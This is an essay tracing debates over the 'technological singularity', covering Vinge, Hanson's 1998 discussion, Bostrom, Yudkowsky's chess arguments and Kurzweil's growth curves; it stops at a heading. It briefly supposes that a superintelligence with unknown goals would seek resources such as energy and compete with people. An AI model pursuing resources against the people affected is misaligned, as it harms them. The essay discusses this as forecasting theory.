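Premise 4 is explicit in a 2001 interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, which says that the result would be "in some sense unknowable" because the creative impetus would no longer come from us. Premise 6 puts the wall near enough in time to trouble a working novelist. The rest of the argument would be just as good without it, but the wall would then be in the far future, where it had never bothered anyone. Premise 1 is plausible for authors, because they have to produce the reasoning themselves. Forecasters don't have to, and critics from 1998 onwards disputed that the premise applies to them.

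Premise 2 is true of only one of Vinge's two kinds of superhuman mind. "Weak superhumanity" is a mind of human quality that runs faster. At a million times human speed, it would live through about 19,000 years in one of our weeks. We could not keep up with it, but with enough patience we could follow any of its thoughts, because each would be one that a human could have. "Strong superhumanity" is a better kind of mind. To explain the difference, Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight after a thousand years of a dog's life.

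The opaque wall therefore requires strong superhumanity, while weak superhumanity is enough for faster progress. If engineers copied human brains into computers and ran the copies a million times faster, the world would change too quickly to forecast, but a historian who had a few centuries to study the changes could still understand them.

Vinge kept writing about the far future. In *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) he divided the galaxy into zones and made superhuman intelligence physically impossible in some of them, so that he could set human stories there. The SF Encyclopedia describes other workarounds, such as telling the story through a character the transformation has left behind. In each case the author avoids thinking like the superhuman minds, which is some evidence that writers found the problem real.

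### One event, two definitions

The phrase "this event" shows how the definitions merge in the essay. Vinge first uses it for the creation of superhuman intelligence, which he dates to between 2005 and 2030. He then says the consequences will be faster progress and the end of the old rules. Finally, he calls "this event" a singularity because it is a point where our models fail. He treats that failure as following from the creation of superhuman intelligence, through reasoning like that of the seven steps above, so he had no reason to ask what to call either one if it occurred without the other.

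A few pages after calling superhumanity the essence of the singularity, Vinge hints at a third definition when he writes of "the intellectual runaway which is the essence of the Singularity". A runaway takes more than one superhuman mind. If a laboratory built a single machine far more intelligent than any person, but the machine could not improve on its own design, there would be superhuman intelligence without a runaway.

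Vinge writes as if he thought people could predict some things about the future beyond the singularity. He expected superhuman minds to communicate at far higher bandwidths than speech allows and to copy and merge parts of themselves, and he thought they might treat us as we treat animals. He argued that no government could prevent the singularity, because a ban would only let a competitor get there first, but that people could still choose better or worse starting conditions. That advice would be useless if nobody could predict anything about the effects of those conditions.

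### The goldfish

Vinge later liked to explain the singularity by comparing Mark Twain with a goldfish. He told Lightspeed that if you brought Twain into the twenty-first century, you could explain our world to him in a day or two, and he would probably enjoy it, but you could never explain it to a goldfish. In this comparison, the world after the singularity would be as incomprehensible to us as ours is to the goldfish.

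This comparison is about explanation, not prediction, since neither Twain nor a goldfish could have predicted the internet. Vinge accepted that earlier inventions had unexpected consequences too, but said the difference was that people could understand those consequences afterward. So even if von Neumann was right that nobody foresees the social effects of ordinary inventions either, incomprehensibility could still set the singularity apart. But incomprehensibility is a much stronger claim than unpredictability, and a failed forecast is not evidence for it.

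Whether the singularity is unintelligible also depends on the observer. Vinge conceded in the same interview that the world after the singularity would be intelligible to people who had amplified their own intelligence. A friend in robotics had told him that it made sense if you were "riding the curve", which the friend intended to do. If one sister accepts a brain implant that amplifies her intelligence and the other refuses, only the second experiences a singularity in the sense of the goldfish comparison. If the singularity is instead defined as the creation of a mind more intelligent than any unaided human, it is the same event for both sisters.

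Vinge's account of what would cause the singularity hardly changed over the years. In a magazine interview by Kelly (1995), *Singular Visionary*, he called his claim "very narrow": if we make machines as smart as humans, machines smarter than any human will soon follow, "and that's it". He was much less consistent about how much we could know about what would happen afterward.

| Year | Where | How Vinge described the world afterwards |
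|---|---|---|
| 1983 | *Omni* | "far beyond our understanding" |
| 1995 | Interview with Kelly | "completely unknowable" |
| 1998 | Message by Vinge | "qualitatively less understandable" |
| 2003 | Interview with Blaschke | "intrinsically unknowable" to people on our side |
| 2005 | Talk by Vinge | "intrinsically less knowable" than before |

Vinge adopted the milder wording of 1998 under pressure. For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998), the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on the concept, and thirteen did. Vinge told them that he had no decisive argument for the strong claim and now found a more level-headed view more plausible, though his intuition still favoured the strong one. He readily conceded that nothing had to become infinite and that very fast growth was only a plausible side effect, but he wrote that a "prediction horizon"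 was part of what he had wanted the term to convey. Hanson lost patience and concluded in the same discussion that by "singularity" Vinge just meant that "big changes will come when we get superhumans".

Vinge came closest to choosing between superhuman intelligence and unpredictability as the definition in the 2001 interview. He said that von Neumann had also expected an unknowable future, which is more than Ulam reported, but that for Vinge himself "the fundamental reason for the technological singularity" was the creation of something smarter than human. On this view, the arrival of superhuman minds would be a singularity even if we understood them perfectly well. Two years later, however, he told Blaschke that the creation of such minds "qualifies for the name" because the world afterwards is unknowable to us. By that standard, the arrival of minds we understood would not be a singularity.

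## 1998 onwards: can unpredictability define the singularity?

When Vinge talked about the singularity, people usually doubted that anyone could build a mind equal to a human one, but most of the commentators Hanson gathered in 1998 did not. Vinge noted in his replies that they objected most often to his claim that superhumans would be unknowable. If that claim is false, the unpredictability definition may describe an event that will never happen, however intelligent machines become.

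### Bostrom's question

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, one of the thirteen commentators in Hanson's discussion, found three separate claims in the word "singularity". "Verticality" is extremely fast technological progress, "superintelligence" is the creation of minds beyond ours, and "unpredictability" is the claim that people cannot know beforehand what the world will be like afterwards. Vinge seemed to believe all three, but Bostrom could not tell whether they were all part of the definition. If superintelligent machines arrived and progress became extremely fast, but people had predicted the results fairly well, it would be unclear whether there had been no singularity or one that Vinge had described wrongly.

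Bostrom called this a purely verbal question, but he wanted an answer so that people would stop talking past each other. Rapid growth, superintelligence and unpredictability can each occur without the others. An economy could grow tenfold in a year by building more of the factories it already has, with predictable results. A superintelligent machine could carry out its owner's published plans exactly. A war could make the future unpredictable without any new technology.

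Hanson had limited the discussion to Vinge's own concept of the singularity because otherwise it would become all things to all people. But the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky told him, in a post to the Extropians email list, *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, that Vinge had not invented the singularity but was "the person who noticed it". If the singularity is an event that people can describe well or badly, unpredictability is a hypothesis about it, and evidence could show the hypothesis to be false. If unpredictability is the definition, the same evidence would show that there was no singularity, but this would hardly reassure someone worried about superintelligent machines.

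### Insects, goldfish and people

People in these debates compared humans to insects as well as to Vinge's goldfish. If posthumans are to us as we are to insects, the argument went, we have no more hope of understanding them than an ant has of understanding a city. The programmer Hal Finney, whom Hanson had invited but who was not among the thirteen, examined this analogy in a post to the email list.

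Finney objected that insects do not understand anything, so their failure to understand people doesn't show what would happen to creatures that do understand things. For a fair comparison, we should ask whether the abilities insects have still work on humans. A butterfly has a sort of working model of the world that it uses to find flowers and avoid predators. It also flees from large animals, including people, and since some people carry nets, its model gets that part of human behavior right. Lice, fleas and cockroaches do even better, and have lived off us for a very long time. Finney concluded that we might predict some simple aspects of posthuman behavior without coming close to appreciating posthuman thought.

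This is a good argument that we wouldn't be totally ignorant, but it isn't very comforting. The butterfly that escapes the net has no defence against a farmer who sprays the plants its caterpillars eat. Its model works for dangers that resemble older ones, but not for the spraying, which may wipe it out. Insects also acquired their models over many generations, as the ones with bad models died, and people dealing with posthumans might not have that much time.

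Hanson attacked the goldfish comparison more directly. It assumes that any creature will be baffled by minds far enough above its own. Hanson thought instead that minds past a certain threshold can consider almost any idea. A goldfish cannot understand us because it seems unable to think abstractly about anything, whereas humans have a general language in which they can state and examine almost any idea. Even a very stupid computer program can follow nearly anything if someone explains it in enough detail, and groups of people understand systems that no member understands alone. Hanson therefore saw "a fog of possibilities, as usual" in the future rather than a wall across it.

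Another commentator, Damien Sullivan, compared people to general-purpose computers. A computer with a large memory can do more than one with a small memory, but both can run any program given enough time and storage, which a wristwatch cannot. He saw no reason to believe that any mind surpasses ours in the way a computer surpasses a wristwatch.

Vinge described a superhuman that would fit Hanson's view. Most of what happens in a human mind is unconscious, and the self-aware part may be quite small. A superhuman's self-aware part might be no deeper than ours but make decisions using extraordinarily good intuitions from its unconscious mind. We could imagine being such a creature, although it would be far more creative and competent than we are.

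Some later evidence from chess supports Hanson. According to a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, experts find few moves by the superhuman program AlphaZero incomprehensible, and many of those make sense once the experts play out a few variations.

But Hanson and Sullivan were arguing against incomprehensibility, and someone could accept their arguments and still hold that the future is unpredictable. If a superhuman mind explained its plans patiently, we might understand them, but we would still not have known them beforehand. As the physicist Michael Nielsen observed in his comment, understanding something doesn't imply being able to predict it. For example, meteorologists understand the atmosphere very well but can't say whether it will rain in Paris two months from today.

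### How much would be unpredictable?

People who call the world after the singularity unpredictable may mean any of the following.

- **Strong unpredictability:** people before the singularity can predict nothing about the world after it.
- **Weak unpredictability:** they cannot predict the details, but they can predict some constraints on what happens.
- **Fading foresight:** forecasts become less reliable the further ahead they look, as they always have.

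One good prediction is enough to refute strong unpredictability. In 1998, Bostrom predicted that a superintelligence would spread through space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. A more modest prediction is also enough. Light takes more than four years to reach the nearest star beyond the Sun, so if the singularity happens in 2040 and nobody has sent a message there before then, nobody on Earth will have received a reply by 2045.

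Nielsen explains in his comment why such predictions are possible. In 1982, researchers showed from elementary quantum mechanics, known since the 1920s, that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. They did not need to know what devices future engineers would try to build. Mathematicians can similarly prove that no ordinary computer program solves certain problems efficiently. Vinge had once suggested that after the singularity, any goal would be attainable if humans could state it and measure success. He conceded that Nielsen had found clear goals that would not be attainable.

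Present physics could be wrong, and superhuman minds might discover this. That is a reason to be less than certain about the prediction, but not to think it as likely to be false as true. Bostrom (2009) pointed out in *The Future of Humanity* that people have some power of prediction if they can rule out even one scenario, or have grounds for thinking one more probable than another.

A defender of strong unpredictability could reply that nobody cares about messages to the stars, and that we can predict nothing *important*. Nielsen himself doubted that we could say much about how political and economic institutions would develop. Two kinds of argument might let us do so, one from competition and one from goals.

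An observer could predict some effects of machine intelligence without being able to follow the machines' reasoning. For example, two mining companies of equal size might both be run by machines whose reasoning no human can follow. If one reinvests enough to grow by 10% a year, while the other spends heavily on monuments and grows by 5%, the first will be about ten times as large after fifty years. Bostrom likewise expected that, if several independent agents competed, economic rationality would make some of their behavior predictable.

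He also suspected that there might be only one such agent. Vinge doubted that there would be separate agents. In a short scenario from 1996, which he attached to his replies, minds merge for large problems and split up for small ones, and the losers of a competition go on contributing what they know, much as bacteria exchange genes. Competition supports predictions only if there are still competitors, and two mining companies that can merge whenever they like are not competitors in the ordinary sense. Vinge later responded similarly to an essay by Hanson on the economics of the singularity. He praised its "spectacular insights", but thought that "weirdness necessarily leaks" into its later part.

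The argument from goals was Bostrom's own. He reasoned that people will create the first superintelligence and so can influence its values, and that it will be powerful enough to make the world match those values. To predict the world after the singularity, we therefore need to work out what the superintelligence's creators will value. He expected a fairly small number of plausible values, each leading towards a different final state, and called this the "track hypothesis". He acknowledged that we might know the track without knowing what the final state would look like. For example, we might know that a superintelligence would fill the universe with as much pleasure as possible, but not which arrangement of matter would do that. The argument also assumes that the creators make no serious mistake in giving the machine its values.

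So strong unpredictability is false. Weak unpredictability is probably true, but by itself it doesn't distinguish the singularity from any other fifty-year period, because it was also true in 1900. People then couldn't predict television, but they could predict that nobody in 2000 would own a perpetual-motion machine.

### A test for a horizon

Hanson (1998), in a July email titled *Re: The Singularity*, pointed out that predicting an event gets harder the further ahead it is, whatever the date. Someone who believes in a singularity must also claim that there is a special date S, and that predictions made before S about times after S have an extra difficulty.

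This claim can be tested, at least in retrospect. Suppose good forecasters normally answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly when looking two years ahead and 70% when looking ten years ahead. Guessing would get 50% right. The invented figures below show what their record might look like with and without a horizon in 2040.

| Forecast made in | About | Right, with fading foresight only | Right, with a horizon in 2040 |
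|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 2035 | 70% | 70% |
| 2035 | 2045 | 70% | 55% |
| 2037 | 2039 | 90% | 90% |
| 2039 | 2041 | 90% | 55% |

If there is a horizon, forecasts that cross it do much worse than equally long forecasts that don't, whereas if accuracy only fades the further ahead we predict, forecasts of the same length do equally well.

Such a record would show when forecasting failed, but not why. If everything began to change ten times faster in 2040, a forecast from 2039 to 2041 would cover as much change as an ordinary eleven-year forecast. Its accuracy would drop to about 70%, even though no mind had become harder to understand.

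Hanson's starting point also has exceptions. Bostrom (2009) gives the example of a traveller whose location is hard to predict one hour into her journey but easy to predict after five hours, when she will have reached her destination. If history is similar, the decade after the singularity could be impossible to forecast and the following century fairly easy, so the singularity would not be a point beyond which all prediction fails.

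### Losing to a stronger player

The most common argument for strong unpredictability uses chess. Yudkowsky described it in a 2007 blog post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as the strong claim of one school of thought about the singularity. The computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. To predict its moves, you would have to play as well as it did. Likewise, to predict what a superhuman mind would do, you would have to be as intelligent as it is. According to this school, the future after such minds exist is therefore absolutely unpredictable.

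The premise about chess is correct. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* explains that if you could always predict Deep Blue's move, you could play as well as Deep Blue by making that move yourself. But the conclusion doesn't follow, and Yudkowsky rejects it. A beginner playing Deep Blue can't predict any of its moves with confidence, but can predict that it will win.

The beginner can predict the result much better than the moves. Suppose Deep Blue makes forty moves in the game, with twenty legal options each time, and the beginner thinks all twenty are equally likely. The chance of guessing the whole sequence is 1 in 20^40, or about 1 in 10^52. Yet the beginner may justifiably be 99% sure of the result.

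Yudkowsky's *Vingean uncertainty* uses an example to show that this confidence about the result does not come from the beginner's beliefs about the moves. In it, a second program, RandomBlue, chooses each move at random, using exactly the probabilities the beginner would give to Deep Blue's moves in that position. The beginner's expectations about the next move are then identical for the two programs, but the beginner expects to lose to Deep Blue and could well beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a strange move, the beginner should suspect that the move is strong for some reason the beginner has missed, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

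The beginner knows that Deep Blue, unlike RandomBlue, selects moves because they lead to winning. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky makes the same point about a friend who drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He can't predict any of the turns, but he can predict that the car will end up at the airport. To predict this, he has to know that the friend wants him to catch his flight, plans well enough to get him there and knows the city.

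The example supports forecasting the result of a stronger mind's actions only when we know its goal and are confident that it has the ability and information to achieve it. If the driver secretly wants Yudkowsky to miss the flight, the same skill and knowledge of the streets will take him somewhere else just as reliably.

The more power someone has, the more you need to know about their goals to predict what will happen. If you know nothing about a stranger's goals, you can still predict that your city will look much the same next week, because one person can't change it much. But if the stranger could rebuild the city overnight, your forecast would depend almost entirely on those unknown goals.

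We also couldn't infer a superintelligence's goal from its intelligence. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, but that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same means, such as acquiring resources. This allows a limited forecast even when the goal is unknown. The forecast is much less informative than knowing who will win a chess game, but it's enough to worry a government. For example, we might predict that a superintelligence would want energy, and that people would have to compete with it or bargain for their share.

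Chess also makes prediction easier because it has rules. According to Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, a novice can't imagine everything a chess program might do, but knows that it won't knock the board over. The rules limit even the strongest possible player, who can't win with only a king left. Outside the game there is no list of legal moves, so people can be surprised by new kinds of action as well as by choices among known ones. The laws of physics are the only rules that a superhuman mind would be certain to obey, and they rule out far less than the rules of chess do.

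### Whose foresight, and when?

Even weak unpredictability might define a singularity if it increased sharply at some date, though the date may differ from person to person. Alexander Chislenko, another of the 1998 commentators, thought it had already arrived for most people, because they had no useful model of how technology and society were developing. He preferred the term "Concept Horizon", since a horizon implies an observer and always stays out of reach.

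The black-hole comparison makes this problem easy to miss, because a black hole's event horizon is in the same place for everyone who stays outside it. Vinge's image requires that kind of boundary, but Chislenko described one more like the horizon at sea, which is different for every ship.

The best reply is to specify the observer, by defining the singularity as the date after which the best human forecasters, without enhanced minds, can no longer predict even two years ahead. A layman's confusion in 1998 then makes no difference. The two-year limit also keeps the boundary from depending on when people make the forecast. Without a fixed length, forecasters in 1950 and 2030 would put the boundary in different places.

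This helps, but we still have to decide which tools the forecasters may use. If they may consult a superhuman AI, and it answers truthfully about its plans, they may predict the future better than ever. If they may not, they could be unable to predict almost anything. Whether the singularity had happened would then depend on whether someone was willing to ask the AI.

Foresight also comes in degrees, and may fail in one field long before another. In *Technological Singularity*, a version of his 1993 essay, Vinge expected the science-fiction writers' difficulty to spread to other creative work, and said he had already heard comic-book writers worry about it. That spread seems likely to take many years. A defender of the unpredictability definition could reply that we often draw lines through gradual changes. Many people call it a recession when output falls for two quarters in a row, and that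 convention is useful though arbitrary.

A convention that defined the singularity by a loss of foresight would need a list of questions as well as a threshold for accuracy, and the choice of list would heavily affect whether and when the singularity occurred. Accuracy would never fall very far if the list included sunrise times, while a list of daily share prices would date the singularity to before computers existed.

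Mike Lorrey, a participant in the list discussion, thought that nobody would ever reach the singularity, because people see further as they become more intelligent, so the horizon of what they can imagine moves ahead of them. He is right if the best forecasters can always see ten years ahead, since the horizon is then always ten years away. But if they can see ten years ahead in 2030, five in 2035 and only one in 2039, the horizon stays at 2040 and they reach it. Lorrey was assuming that forecasters improve as quickly as the world changes, which is true only of people who enhance themselves, if of anyone.

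Vinge agreed that "horizon" would be a more accurate word for what someone who became superhuman would see. He still preferred "singularity" because the change would probably be as great as that from a chimpanzee to a human, and because people might not remain the same people through it. He compared this to an embryo becoming a child, a change too large for "enhanced embryo" to be a natural description of the child. Both reasons concern the size of the change and what becomes of those who undergo it, so they support some other definition better than one based on unpredictability.

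### Unpredictable pasts and predictable futures

Nobody in 1750 could have described the life of a factory town in 1900. If being unpredictable over the long range makes something a singularity, the Industrial Revolution was one too, and some writers accept this. Vinge replies with a comparison to Mark Twain, but that reply is about comprehension, so Hanson's objections apply to it instead. The two-year test gives a better answer, because people in 1750 could forecast everyday life in 1752 quite well, and the same was true in most places throughout industrialization.

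War is a harder case, because by the two-year test either the First World War or a general nuclear war could be a singularity. In early 1914, most Europeans would have made badly mistaken forecasts about 1916. The aftermath of a general nuclear war would be even harder to predict, and such a war would require no new invention.

The obvious repair is to count a loss of foresight only if technology more advanced than ours, or more precisely a superhuman mind, causes it. That excludes 1914, but the definition now depends mostly on the cause. If superhuman minds arrive without any loss of foresight, we face Bostrom's verbal question again, and the answer sometimes matters.

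Bostrom (2009) describes a very stable political system, kept in place by much greater powers of surveillance and population control. If a superintelligence established such a system in 2040, and everyone knew beforehand that it would, the rulers, the laws and everybody's occupation would be fixed for a thousand years. The future would be easy to predict, so this would not be a singularity under the unpredictability definition, although few events could matter more to the people living under the system.

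The definition is therefore both too broad and too narrow. Requiring a particular cause can exclude the unpredictable war, but the definition would still leave out the predictable tyranny.

### What planners can do with it

Bostrom and Hanson both complained that unpredictability had become a "mental block". Hanson quoted Anders Sandberg's remark that talk of an unknowable future ends inquiry just as "It is the Will of God" does, and asked Vinge to rebuke the fans who told others not to try to understand that future. Vinge didn't quite do so, but answered that if the transition were slow, speculating about superhumans would be "a matter of life and death". Bostrom's practical worry was that if nobody can know anything about the world after the singularity, nobody can have a reason to prefer one way of bringing it about to another.

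One reply is that uncertainty about an outcome is a good reason to act. A family that hears a dam may burst should leave the valley even if it doesn't know which streets will flood. Transpolitica argues that we can expect superintelligent beings to have intentions we cannot now conceive, and still be sure that the changes will be profound.

Preparing for the future requires some predictions, even if only that water will run downhill. Bostrom (2009) made this point against Michael Crow and Daniel Sarewitz, who had written that preparation requires knowledge, a capacity to learn and healthy institutions, not accurate prediction. Learning from experience is useful only if the future will resemble the past in some respect, and choosing institutions that can adapt means predicting which ones will. Planning is therefore possible under weak unpredictability, which leaves some constraints to plan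 around, but not under strong unpredictability.

Vinge's best defence of the unpredictability definition starts with the word "singularity", which he told his critics he had borrowed for the idea of a place where a smooth, simple model fails and people need a more complicated description. If that is what the word means, a technological singularity is a point where our models of society fail, and no other definition fits the word as well. Knowing where that point lies would also be very useful. Pension fund managers assume that today's workers will earn wages for forty years, retire and die at roughly known ages. If those assumptions will fail in 2040, the managers need to know now, even if nobody can tell them what will replace wages or retirement.

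This is a strong case, and it explains why the definition survives. But the borrowed meaning is weaker than it sounds, because a model's own limitations can be the only reason it fails. For example, longitude is undefined at the North Pole. A navigator who relies on it there will have trouble, but someone walking across the pole notices nothing unusual, and a different coordinate system removes the problem. Vinge's own wording allows for this, since saying that a place needs a more complicated description implies that one exists.

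The pension fund's case supports the same conclusion, because its managers have to know which assumptions will fail. The fund needs a very different plan if people stop earning wages but still die at the usual ages than if they keep working and live to three hundred. "Our models will fail in 2040" is useful as a warning about particular models, and it becomes more useful as someone adds what will cause the failure and what will still hold. A warning good enough to act on therefore contains a fair number of predictions.

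After reading Vinge's replies, Hanson was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", and he moved the dispute to how soon the future would become so hard to envision. On 7 September 1998 he wrote that most thoughtful people would accept that our descendants' world could be very hard for us to envision in a billion years, if enough of them survived and kept improving their technology. Vinge was suggesting that the same change would probably take only a few years once superhuman machines existed.

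## 1999 to 2016: Kurzweil's pace of change and the sorting of rival meanings

A year after Hanson's discussion with Vinge, the inventor Ray Kurzweil published *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), in which he argued that technology advances along regular curves that people can use to forecast the coming century. His next book on the subject, *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), made the word "singularity" widely known and tied it to those curves.

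### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil called the regularity the law of accelerating returns. As Kurzweil explained in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), it has three main parts.

1. Each stage of evolution, biological or technological, creates methods that the next stage uses, so progress speeds up.
2. When a technology becomes more cost-effective, people put more resources into improving it, which speeds it up again.
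3. Any particular method eventually reaches its limits, and people then replace it with another, so that growth as a whole continues.

Kurzweil's best evidence came from computing. He plotted 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers by the speed that $1,000 would buy. That speed doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. Moore's law covers only the last part of the curve, after the periods of mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. He could therefore predict that Moore's law would end by 2019 without expecting computing to slow down.

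He then generalized to technology as a whole, whose rate of progress he thought was doubling every decade, so the twenty-first century would contain roughly 20,000 years of progress at the pace of 2000. That figure is right if the pace rises in steps, with the first decade at twice the pace of 2000, the second at four times, and the last at 1,024 times. If the pace rises smoothly, the total is about 14,800 years. Either way, there would be about a thousand times as much progress in the twenty-first century as in the twentieth.

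It's much less clear what a "year of progress" is. Engineers can measure calculations per second, but nobody has a unit for progress in general, so Kurzweil relied partly on lists of milestones such as the first cells, the wheel and the World Wide Web. According to Sandberg, the forecaster Theodore Modis collected such milestones and fitted them to an S-curve, which rises ever faster until its midpoint and then levels off. The present fell about halfway up the curve. Kurzweil replotted the same data and found that the rate of change was doubling every decade.

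In a chapter of the 2012 collection *Singularity Hypotheses*, edited by Eden, Moor and colleagues, Modis later suggested a simpler explanation for why milestones crowd into recent history. People remember recent events better than old ones and think them more important. His own list ends with the internet and the sequencing of the human genome, and he wondered whether anyone would have heard of the internet in a thousand years. If he is right, a list drawn up in 1900 or 2300 would also show history speeding up towards the year it was written.

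### A period instead of an event

In *The Six Epochs* (2005), the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil defined the singularity as "a future period" in which technology changes so fast, and affects people so deeply, that "human life will be irreversibly transformed". For Vinge it was an event, the creation of superhuman intelligence, which the people who brought it about might be able to date to the day. A period can't be dated that precisely, and Kurzweil thought that people in 2005 were already in the early stages of the transition.

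He did give a date, though. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his forecasts that AI will be able to do everything a human being can by 2029, and that by 2045 people will have multiplied their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. The second date depends heavily on the choice of a billionfold increase, which takes about thirty doublings. At one doubling a year, a millionfold threshold would put the singularity in 2035 and a trillionfold threshold would put it in 2055.

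The general pace of change doesn't single out 2045 either. If it doubles every decade, it will be 16 times the pace of 2000 in 2040, 23 times in 2045 and 32 times in 2050. The phrase "so rapid" in Kurzweil's definition implies a threshold but doesn't specify it. The definition needs one because only speed separates his singularity from the spread of farming, which also transformed human life deeply and irreversibly but took thousands of years.

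Kurzweil's 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, keeps both dates but changes the subtitle from "When Humans Transcend Biology" to "When We Merge with AI". He explains in it that "singularity" is a metaphor for a change too radical for people to comprehend with their present intelligence, though he expects them to enhance their minds quickly enough to adapt. This brings him closer to Vinge than he was in 2001.

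### Forecasting past the horizon

In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil recalled that when he wrote his first book, in the 1980s, he found it hard to look beyond the arrival of superhuman machines. After twenty years of thinking about it, he felt he could. He wrote that human brains were limited but had "sufficient powers of abstraction" to make meaningful statements about life after the singularity. He expected most experience to move into virtual reality and most intelligence to be nonbiological, but he expected civilization to remain human.

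This contradicts Vinge less than it appears to, because the two men were partly talking about different things. Kurzweil's curves project how much capability people will have, while Vinge thought that superhuman minds would make it impossible to foresee what anyone would do with it. In 1985 an engineer could have used such a curve to predict the computing power of a telephone in 2010, but not that its owner would use it to take photographs of meals.

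One of Kurzweil's own forecasts shows how much the two can differ. At a conference in 2003, James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, predicted that in fifty years people would have drugs that let them eat as much as they liked without gaining weight. Kurzweil replied that scientists had already done this in mice and that the drugs would be available in five to ten years. They were not, and the drugs that changed the treatment of obesity in the 2020s work mainly by reducing appetite. The law of accelerating returns did not support his forecast, since it implied that fifty years of work at the 2003 pace would take about twenty years, not five to ten. Kurzweil based his confidence on the mouse results, and a curve of general progress could not show whether the method would work in people.

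Kurzweil's singularity also depends on the observer. He wrote that growth would always remain finite, and that it would only *appear* to rupture human history, at least to "unenhanced biological humanity". People who had merged with the machines would presumably find the same decade fast but manageable. Although Kurzweil rejected Vinge's conclusion about forecasting, his definition has the same problem as Vinge's comparison with the goldfish, because the rupture exists for unenhanced people but not for enhanced ones.

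### The knee of the curve

Kurzweil thought technology was reaching the "knee of the curve", which a later summary of his argument describes as the point where an exponential curve turns from largely horizontal to largely vertical. Modis objected that exponential curves do not have knees. The apparent knee depends on the graph's scale.

If a quantity doubles every ten years and its curve seems to lift off at a tenth of the graph's height, that knee will always be 33 years before the right-hand edge, because a tenfold increase takes 3.3 doublings.

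| Last year on the graph | Year of the apparent knee |
|---|---|
| 1950 | 1917 |
| 2000 | 1967 |
| 2050 | 2017 |
| 2100 | 2067 |

All four graphs show the same growth. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal multiplications, the curve becomes a straight line with no knee. To someone living at any date on the curve, the past would look flat and the future steep.

Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, adds that the choice of unit matters as much as the choice of graph. Exponential growth in intelligence becomes linear if we measure intelligence by its logarithm, and intelligence, unlike computing, has no obvious unit.

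Kurzweil tells a parable that suggests a reply. The owner of a lake sees that lily pads cover less than 1% of it and goes on holiday. The pads double every few days, and when he comes back a few weeks later they have covered the lake and killed his fish. This lake does have a critical date, seven doublings after the pads covered just under 1%, but the date is critical because of the size of the lake, not because of anything in the curve. If the lake were a thousand times larger, the pads would need ten more doublings to cover it.

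To repair the pace definition in this way, we need to know what corresponds to the lake. The obvious candidate is the human mind, because computing power becomes critical when machines can match or exceed it. This gives the curve a special point, but the definition then depends on superhuman intelligence, and the curve only helps to date its arrival.

Modis tried another fix, defining the knee as the moment when a technology begins to affect society very seriously, but argued that little growth would remain after it. Real growth follows S-curves, which are hard to distinguish from exponentials at first. When an S-curve reaches 13% of its ceiling, the matching exponential is still only 15% higher. Modis thought that nothing below about a tenth of its final size could have a serious impact, and compared it to a tree seedling vulnerable to rabbits. In his three examples (American oil production,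 transistors on a chip and world population), he placed the knee between 7% and 13% of the ceiling. A technology at its knee could therefore grow at most about fourteenfold before reaching its ceiling.

This argument depends mostly on the claim about seedlings, which is wrong as a general rule. A newborn elephant weighs only about 2% as much as an adult, but it can knock a man over. Whether something affects us depends on its size compared with us, not with what it will become. The forecasts haven't been very accurate either. Modis expected the number of transistors on a chip to grow less than eightfold after about 2012. Intel's Poulson processor, which he used as his next data point, had about 3 billion. By 2020 Nvidia was selling a different kind of chip with 54 billion.

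Kurzweil answered Modis in the same volume. He agreed that every method follows an S-curve, but said that people keep starting new methods and that physics leaves room for computing to become trillions of times more cost-effective. Oil production, one of Modis's own examples, later supported the point about new methods. American output had been falling for decades when hydraulic fracturing reversed the decline, and by 2018 it had passed its 1970 record. But Kurzweil's reply is about how long growth can last, and it doesn't answer the objection that the knee moves with the scale, since even an exponential that continued forever would have no special point.

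### A growing exponent

A worse problem for a definition based on pace is that plain exponential growth adds the same percentage each year, in 2045 as in 1950. Kurzweil therefore also needs his claim that this percentage is itself rising, as the falling doubling times in computing seemed to show.

His model, which Sandberg reviews, can be written as

dW/dt = k·N·W

where W is the world's knowledge, N is the computing resources available for adding to it, and k is a constant. If N stays fixed, knowledge grows exponentially. Kurzweil assumed that N itself grows exponentially, as N0·exp(gt), which gives

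W = W0·exp[(k·N0/g)·(exp(gt) − 1)]

This is double exponential growth. The doubling time keeps shrinking, but W is finite at every date.

Sandberg asks why N should grow at a fixed rate, independently of knowledge. If better knowledge also helped people produce computers faster, the equation would become essentially the one behind von Foerster's doomsday, with infinite knowledge at a finite date. In a discussion with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec, Kurzweil argued for a slower formula, in which growth is proportional to W·log W, because a network with twice as many users serves twice as many people but is only slightly more valuable to each. That formula also gives a double exponential, but squaring the logarithm produces a finite-time singularity. Kurzweil ruled out the faster formulas partly because infinite information seemed unlikely. This isn't a good reason, since von Foerster's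 formula also ended in infinity and still did well for three decades.

A growing exponent can make one period faster than another, but no point on the curve is special. On a logarithmic scale, double exponential growth looks like ordinary exponential growth, and the position of its knee depends on how the graph is drawn.

The evidence that the exponent is growing is also mixed. Kurzweil counted slightly more than 32 doublings in computer performance between the Second World War and 2001, and in 2012 he put the improvement since the start of computing at "trillions fold", or at least 41 doublings. These figures are loose, but the difference of nine doublings in eleven years is about the pace he had already reported in 2001. Hanson found little sign of recent acceleration in the economy as a whole. World output grew fairly steadily from 1950 to 2003, despite the computer.

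### Hanson's jumps between growth rates

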